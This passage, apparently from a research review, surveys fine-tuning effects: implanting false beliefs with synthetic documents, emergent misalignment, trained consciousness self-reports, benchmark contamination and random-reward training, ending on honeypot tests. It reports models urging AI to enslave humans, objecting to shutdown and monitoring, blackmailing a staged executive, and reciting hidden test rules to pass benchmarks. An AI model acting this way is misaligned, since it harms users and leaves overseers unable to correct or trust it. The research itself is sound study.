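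Gekhman and colleagues (2024) give a second warning in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on short questions and answers, including some it could already answer and some that contained new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage.

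Later experiments suggest that the speed and the damage depend on how the facts are presented. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent events and to write a structured fact sheet, news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds about each one. They mixed this material into ordinary web text, at 5 per cent of the total, and trained several open models on it. To test verbatim memory, they gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test usable knowledge, they asked multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

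The models fitted the fact sheets fastest, with a training loss near zero, but the fact sheets helped them least with the questions. The varied documents helped most, although a person would probably find a fact sheet easier to learn from. Repetition may partly explain why the fact sheets helped less, since there were far fewer of them than documents and the models saw each one more often. When the invented material made up half or all of the training text, the models seemed only to memorise it word for word.

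The models also improved on questions about invented events that were not in their training documents, almost as much as on questions about events that were. Some of the gain must therefore have come from learning what this sort of fiction is like, or from overlap between the stories. Consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' warning, the correct answers to real trivia questions became less probable during training, but the same happened when the models trained on web text alone, so the invented facts don't seem to have been the cause.

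A fact memorised in one rigid form can still become useful. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol, as in "Gene Finley [symbol] Cody Ross". The symbol stood for a relation such as "mother", but the models had no way of knowing this. There were 100 pairs for each of five relations. After 20 passes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36 per cent of ordinary questions about these people correctly.

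Wu and colleagues then trained the model for one more pass on half of the pairs, this time using a real question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on the facts left out of this second stage reached 76 per cent. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For facts about authors, one pair and one question wording were enough to reach 76 per cent accuracy on new wordings after eight passes.

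The second stage worked better when the model had memorised the facts more thoroughly. It brought accuracy on new wordings to 35 per cent after three passes of rote learning on the author facts, and to 98 per cent after 20 passes. The model had already stored the associations but lacked a link from the question to the right one. A failed paraphrase test therefore doesn't prove that a fact is absent, or that the model will still be unable to retrieve it after further training. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could use the second stage to give stored pairs a harmful meaning, for example by turning "is the mother of" into "is abusing".

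### Implanting false facts

Trainers who want a model to use a chosen statement, and not merely repeat it, can apply the lesson about varied documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far this goes with 24 false facts, most of them implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. They then compared three methods:

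- *Prompting* puts the false fact in the instructions that the model reads before the user's question. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *Mechanistic editing* changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new answer, for example so that the best temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F in place of 350°F.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains an adapter on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

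Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the false fact affected tasks that didn't ask about it directly. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both made models use the false fact in such tasks, except for the most absurd facts. Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of the fact but not the others.

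The researchers also tested whether models would give up the false fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, Claude argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave it up, but models trained on documents mostly kept to it, and some argued back with details from the invented world. Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

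Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. A probe trained to tell true general-knowledge statements from false ones classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model at once, then used a probe to look for any single direction in the activations that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The results depended on how plausible the false fact was.

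| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | held | detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | held | detected 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | mostly held | detected |
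| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often failed | detected |

The top row overstates the effect of training, because the untrained model already leaned towards many of these false versions. The true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had been surprising. The bottom row shows that a trained answer can vary with the task. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to find the error in a text. A probe can also pick up accidental differences, such as the many words for surprise in the generated documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false.

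The tests of implications also have a weakness, because the documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, and some may have covered consequences close to the ones tested. This is less likely for the estimates, which were several steps removed from the fact.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two successful methods. The researchers trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with that fact stated in the prompt, so that it would learn to adopt any fact the prompt contained. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model still abandoned its answers in longer arguments, unlike models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

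These results suggest that training on a thousand question-and-answer pairs will make a chatbot say it is not conscious, while training on a large and varied set of documents might also change its answers to related questions. They also suggest that the denial will be fragile wherever it conflicts with much else the model has learned.

### Side effects far from the training examples

Training can also change answers it wasn't meant to change. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained on the synthetic documents alone brought up the false fact in unrelated conversations, so they had to add ordinary web pages to the training data. A more alarming case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful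 or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the target code was the same.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to train a narrow behaviour without causing broader misalignment. They fine-tuned models with adapters on several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice, and had other models rate the answers to unrelated questions. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more harmful its other answers became. They then tried a range of learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that fitted the financial advice equally well and was meaningfully less harmful elsewhere.

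This doesn't prove that no such solution exists. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than one that is misaligned only on the narrow topic. That would be another case of inductive bias, because "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else".

The effect varied a lot between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards, and their predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variance. Training also shifted the activations for the trained and test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike where the two sets of prompts had overlapped more beforehand. We would expect this from the formula for the last layer, though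 the evidence is a correlation.

Some of the damage may come from losing earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated ones caused some.

Teaching models not to claim a mind of their own may also have side effects. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small chat models to rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have. Without retraining the models, they removed an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests in one condition, and added a direction associated with claiming to be conscious in another.

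| What the model rated | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots in general | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

The human average for animals was 6.25, so the unchanged models rated animals unusually low. Removing the refusal direction also raised expressed belief in God, but scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed about the same. Kim, Street and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models attribute less mind to many other things as well as to themselves. However, removing a direction isn't quite the same as undoing the training, so the figures measure the training's effects only indirectly.

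### What a trained self-description is evidence of

Developers can train a model to express feelings and self-awareness, or to sound more machine-like. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, did both with five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?" and "Do you want to continue existing?", and used 90 for training. The model gave four answers to each question, and its original version scored them for how strongly they expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other copies with the reward's sign reversed, which made those copies more machine-like.

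Ishikawa and colleagues ran each version five times per model, for 50 runs in total. The models trained to express feelings also did so on the ten questions they had held back. These models were less easily swayed by a user's mistaken opinion than the machine-like copies, but did worse on a test of truthful answers. The reward didn't depend on whether a model had feelings, so the resulting statements can't be evidence that it does.

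Ishikawa and colleagues also describe *The consciousness cluster* (2026), in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text where the models claimed to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy, none of which the training text mentioned. The effect was strongest in GPT-4.1 and weaker in two open models.

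In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that when a model has been trained to claim or deny inner states, its statements are no evidence of whether it has them. Šekrst traced the denials of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to its training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pretraining data, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations used for fine-tuning. Pretraining on four trillion tokens had taught the model to write stories about chatbots that talk about themselves, but it spoke as such a chatbot by default only after fine-tuning.

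The finished model's answers also changed with the prompt. It answered no to "Are you conscious?" 23 times out of 25. When it had to answer in one word without hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it nearly always described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong. An instruction to ignore guidelines suggests which answer the user wants, so that result is weak evidence on its own. The one-word prompt contains no such hint, and it still changed about a third of the answers.

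Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on the state it describes. The results of Kim, Street and colleagues raise doubt about whether the first condition is met, because their models never rated themselves significantly differently from chatbots in general. Šekrst also objects to reading too much into the second intervention. The researchers built the consciousness direction from the difference between claiming and denying consciousness, so adding it shows that a model's answers depend on its tendency to give such answers.

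*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) reports on conversations with 115 models. Models that began by denying any preferences went on to deny experiences in 52 to 63 per cent of cases, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for the rest. DeTure argues more widely that a model trained to misdescribe its own states can't be trusted about anything else concerning itself. The data don't support so broad a claim, since a habit of denial in one type of conversation needn't affect a model's reports about, say, its confidence in a sum.

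The case for the other position rests on reports that models weren't trained to give. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. They fine-tuned two models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences, for example a certain weight for each feature of a product, but never told the models the weights. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature, and their reports correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights.

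Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 on new kinds of choices. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the models had before any of this training, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. So training a model to talk about itself can make its statements more accurate, when the trainer rewards accuracy and can check it. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences themselves, and the model could recall that fact without examining how it makes a choice.

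Other work finds that models do not always describe their trained behaviour accurately. According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviours they have learned, but need training to do so reliably. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that accurate self-description appeared long after the trained behaviour, and quite suddenly. A model can therefore have a trait for much of its training without being able to report it.

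Consistency alone doesn't show whether a statement is true. The cake model was consistent when it programmed an oven for 450°F, and so were Chua and colleagues' models when they objected to being shut down. Their answers to questions they weren't trained on showed how deeply training had changed them, which helps in predicting what they will do, but those answers did not independently support the statements the trainers had taught them.

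The same problem affects attempts to check a model's denials by examining its internal states. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked open models whether they were sentient and applied several truth classifiers to their activations. The models said no, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful, which the paper counts as evidence against sentience. But Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classified implanted falsehoods as true. If fine-tuning installed the denials in the same way, we should expect them to look sincere whether or not they are correct.

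Plunkett and colleagues could check a model's reports about its preferences because they had set those preferences themselves. No one has a comparable measurement of consciousness, so no one can check whether a model's "Yes" or "No" is true. Šekrst writes that it would count against the sceptical view if a model's reports about itself stayed the same however the question was framed, and training had not made them so. To rule out training as the cause, researchers would need access to the training data, which the developers of the largest models rarely publish.

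## Test questions in the training data

People can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem, but not its claim to be conscious. Still, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or stored it during training. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is called *contamination*. To measure how much it raises scores, researchers deliberately add test questions to the data in known amounts.

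### From one copy to 3,162

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added the 5,000 problems and solutions of the MATH test set, about 1.4 million tokens in all, to training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set, with a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The models then wrote out a solution to every problem, and a program checked the final answers.

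With 10 or fewer copies of the test, scores stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to almost the maximum. The test then made up about 20 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 2 per cent of the largest's. At the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, even the smallest model had room for the whole test many times over. Scores stayed low with fewer copies because the models needed more repetition, not more space.

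Schaeffer and colleagues then made two new versions of the problems, one with different wording but the same numbers, and one with the same wording but different numbers and therefore different answers. The contaminated models got at most 0.02 per cent of these problems right. They had stored particular texts rather than learned to solve that kind of problem. However, the uncontaminated models also scored about zero, because models this small can't do competition mathematics. The experiment therefore can't show what contamination does to a model that could solve some of the problems without it.

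A single copy had almost no effect on the scores, but it had a large effect on the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the usual formula for how the loss on the test solutions falls as the amount of computation C grows:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

E is the loss that a model would approach with unlimited computation. Its estimated value was 3.594 nats per token for clean training text and 0.0347 for text containing 316 copies of the test. Almost all the models trained on even one copy already had a loss below 3.594.

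These results suggest that a trace of the test can show up in a model's loss long before it shows up in the model's score. They also imply that one copy of the test lowers the loss more than an infinite amount of computation on clean text would, but this is less certain because the clean floor is extrapolated from five small models trained on one kind of web text. That floor is a loss of 3.594 nats, which means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 36. Large models trained on plenty of mathematics almost certainly do better.

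### Why stored solutions are fragile

The loss falls before the model can recite a solution, because reciting requires getting every token right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples according to these probabilities, it recites a 100-token solution without error 37 per cent of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2 per cent of the time. An unexpected word may also stop the model from reciting the rest, though a model that is working the problem out can often recover.

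Users can reduce slips by lowering the *temperature*, a number by which the model divides its scores before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature favours the most probable token, and at zero the model always selects it. If the correct token has a probability of 0.99 at each step and a single rival has 0.01, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, raising them from 99:1 to about 9,800:1. The chance of reciting all 400 tokens then rises from 2 to 96 per cent.

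Scores hardly changed at temperatures up to 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with a factor of about 2 for models trained on ten copies or fewer. In the largest model, trained on 316 copies, the same change lowered accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens.

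Real solutions become easier to continue as they go on, because the text so far identifies the problem more and more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t was usually close to E + A × t^(−α), where A, α and the floor E depend on the model and the number of copies. Adding this up over a solution of T tokens gives the chance of reciting all of it:

P(T) ≈ exp( −E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) )

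If E is clearly above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero, the outcome depends on α. With A = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the chance is 17 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.04 per cent for 1,600. With A = 1 and α = 2, it is about 37 per cent for both lengths, because the risk of error falls so quickly from one token to the next that the later tokens add little to the total. A heavily contaminated model can therefore recite solutions of almost any length, but a higher temperature can destroy this ability.

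Further training also weakens the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, adding only new web pages. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, as copies of the test became a smaller share of their training data. It began to raise the loss at 32 copies for models with 34 million parameters and at a single copy for those with 93 million, so the larger models lost their advantage more easily.

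They also fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, which are similar but not identical to the test problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases, by up to 2.8 nats. The contaminated models learned something general about such problems but also forgot the stored solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test loss. A fall in test score after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the model has forgotten memorized test answers, though a developer would normally conclude that the training had done damage.

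Bordt and colleagues had already observed this kind of forgetting on seven multiple-choice tests, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. To save computation, they repeated different parts of each test a different number of times within a single training run. As Schaeffer and colleagues report, the benefit of contamination shrank as the models trained on more fresh text.

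Contamination should help sooner on a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to make the right option slightly more probable than the others. If the right option has a probability of 0.24 and the most probable wrong option has 0.25, raising the right option by two percentage points corrects the answer. The answer is also only a few tokens long, so the model has few chances to make an error.

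Developers now train on far more text than either study used. Llama 3 8B was trained on over 90 times as many tokens as the rule of 20 per parameter suggests, so a test that appeared once, early in training, may well no longer affect its answers. A test that appeared near the end of training is more likely to still affect them.

### Tests that memory helps to pass

Nobody outside the developer knows how many copies of a test a deployed model has seen, so the evidence is indirect. The most detailed case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers used from 2024 as a standard measure of coding ability. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see.

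In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4 per cent of the tasks:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail.
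- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various problems.

One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The original solution added a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests load a function with that name, but the task description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem perfectly but gives its function a different name fails because the tests can't start. In another task, the original fix dealt with three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

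To pass such a test, a model has to guess the missing detail or remember it from the published fix, so contamination helps more than it would on a fair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the web framework Django, and then implemented it.

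This shows that the model had information from after the fix, but not necessarily that it was trained on SWE-bench. Django's release notes describe the parameter, and a human programmer who uses Django might know it too. Remembering how a popular library works is useful in real programming. It becomes a problem when people read the score as a measure of how well a model solves tasks it hasn't seen.

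The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, but it still amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole test. A model with no memory of the fixes that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so better programming could add little, and much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks where success depended on memory or a lucky guess.

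OpenAI also looked for contamination directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered about the task. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2, given part of a one-sentence summary, reproduced the exact new condition in the code.

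The Claude example is weaker evidence because Claude could have memorized the text without ever seeing the fix. It quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix had deleted these lines, so they had been in the library's public code before. GPT-5's hints could also have revealed part of an answer, although OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest examples for this. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks that each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material but not how much this raised their scores.

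A model can remember part of a fix and still fail the task. *SaltBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 15 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the model solved 13. On the two it failed, it wrote lines of the original fix before opening any file that could have shown them.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks. Models showed less knowledge of this test, and none reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best models had already scored 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have remembered the solutions, but some of the broken tasks also had tests so incomplete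 that a partial solution could pass.

### Base models that recite the test

A model's own output can provide stronger evidence. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Pengfei Liu and colleagues examined four recent *base models*, which have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. Researchers usually test such a model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new question. A base model just continues the text, so after answering it may write more questions in the same format. Liu and colleagues let the models continue and compared these extra questions with the rest of the test set.

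Some of them were real test questions that appeared nowhere in the input. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in the test file, in order, with the official solutions and the original misspelling "examble". The table shows the share of each test that the models reproduced. A question counts only if the model wrote all of it word for word, along with any answer options and the correct answer. Differences in spacing and capital letters are ignored.

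| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

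A model is unlikely to write a whole question, its options and its answer by chance. WinoGrande, one of the study's tests, is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can construct the other. All four models reproduced 12.6 to 14.4 per cent of it, and Liu and colleagues don't count this as leakage. A result of zero doesn't prove that a model's training data contained no test questions, because the method catches only the questions that the model happens to write.

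Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports pretraining on 33.5 trillion tokens. The experiments with known doses suggest that a model would forget most of a test that appeared only once in so much text. ERNIE therefore probably trained on many copies of these tests, or trained on them late in the process. It also recited the questions in order, which suggests that it trained on the test files themselves and not just on scattered web pages that quoted them. This evidence doesn't show whether Baidu included the tests on purpose. Baidu offers the model as a starting point for other developers, who would inherit the stored answers.

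To estimate how much the leaked questions had raised the scores, Liu and colleagues marked all answers to them as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, moving it from first to last among the four models, and its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7 per cent. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are too low as measures of ability, because ERNIE could probably have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them in training.

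### Requirements that nobody gave the agent

Contamination can also enter after pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a November 2026 report from R40 Research on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. R40 ran the model on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a computer's command line. In 23.3 per cent of attempts, the model's output included rules that existed only in the hidden tests, presented as if they had been part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When R40 changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

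Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 63 tasks, with one attempt at each and another language model as judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on nine tasks and Kimi K3 on one. When they instead asked the models to list their instructions, and started the answer for them, the figures were 34 out of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 out of 66 for Kimi K3.

Some of these cases are more convincing than others. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. It doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so the model may have supplied them from general knowledge. In another task, on measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to apply it, but rejected it because of a prohibition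 that appears nowhere in the task. Its final answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the newer Kimi model is built on the same base as the older one and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. The two models therefore seem to share the same pretraining, and the newer one probably picked up the hidden rules afterwards. It could have done so without being shown the text of the tests. If training rewarded it for passing these tests or close copies of them, attempts that happened to follow an unstated rule would have earned more reward, and the model would have learned the rule by trial and error.

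Researchers can also change the task and measure how far the score falls, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its developers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 of them, such as requiring lowercase file names. When Liu and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. The changes may have made some tasks harder, which would explain part of the drop. Even if contamination caused the whole drop, both models still solved more than four fifths as many tasks as before.

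A smaller experiment with multiple-choice questions had a similar result. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions and gave both versions to six well-known models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 56.4 per cent with the rewording, although two of the models improved. With only 100 questions, chance accounts for some of the differences. Neither experiment produced anything like the fall to zero in the small models, which had only the stored text to rely on.

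### Higher scores from random rewards

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has produced strange evidence on contamination. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH test problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the Qwen models also improved when training rewarded only the format of an answer, or rewarded wrong answers.

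A random reward goes to right and wrong answers equally often, so on average it shouldn't make either more probable. Any improvement on the test must therefore have come from something the model already had in some form. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

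*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination. Its researchers gave models the first 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6 per cent of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 per cent, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The researchers then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability, while random and incorrect rewards did not. On this account, training with random rewards made the model more likely to retrieve solutions it had stored in pretraining.

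Shao and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, based on *clipping*, which limits how much a token's probability can rise or fall in one round of training, often to 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.02 can then rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore cuts short chance increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so random rewards gradually strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in code. If this habit helps it solve problems, strengthening the habit raises the score even if the model has not memorised any answers.

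Other researchers dispute both explanations. *Checking the Checkers* describes their view that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems are not contaminated, because none of their sources are on the list that Alibaba published for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes it less likely that the model had already been trained on those problems, but it could still have memorised answers to the test. The paper notes that Alibaba's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

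*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) makes it harder to attribute every gain in accuracy to contamination. It trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on inputs that contained an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of a problem. The model's accuracy on separate, real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in Llama 3.1 8B, which could complete only 19 of the MATH-500 problems.

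Since these inputs contained no problems, the training can't have given the models practice on test questions or prompted them to recite particular solutions. It probably made them more consistent in applying a method they already had, for instance by working step by step and giving the answer in the required form. Stored answers may still explain why Qwen2.5-Math gained so much on MATH-500 and so little on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Under either explanation, developers can't assume that a 20-point rise in score after training means the model learned any mathematics, unless a random reward fails to produce the same rise.

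## Training towards a test without copying its questions

A model's score can also rise because its training examples resemble the test, even if they include none of the test's questions. The examples might share the test's format, setting or scoring rule. A search for leaked questions won't detect them because they don't match the test word for word. The model may or may not also perform better outside the test, depending on what it learned from the examples.

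### What practice adds

To earn a mark for a problem on a mathematics test, a model has to solve it and write the answer where the scoring program looks for it. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of the problems but puts its answer in the right place only 60 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, it scores 42 per cent. Practice on a few thousand other problems in the same format could teach it where to put the answer and raise the score to 70 per cent, without enabling it to solve any more problems than before.

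Model B can solve 60 per cent of the problems and always uses the right format. It beats model A by 18 points before the practice and loses by 10 points after it. A tester could compare the two models' mathematical ability by giving both the same practice first.

The OLMo 2 model that was trained on random tokens instead of problems probably gained in this way. Training on real problems usually also teaches a model something, as it did for most of the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned.

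Practice is more of a problem for tests of behaviour than for mathematics tests. The questions in a mathematics test are a sample of the problems people might want solved, but a staged opportunity for blackmail stands for every situation in which a model might harm someone to reach its goal. Training on staged blackmail could change what the model does in those scenarios and little else.

### Ten thousand examples of good behaviour

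In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to an organisation's email learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle stopped the shutdown.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave. They used three *honeypots*, tests that tempt the model to misbehave. One tested for blackmail, one for sabotaging research and one for framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it couldn't have memorised them. On average, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

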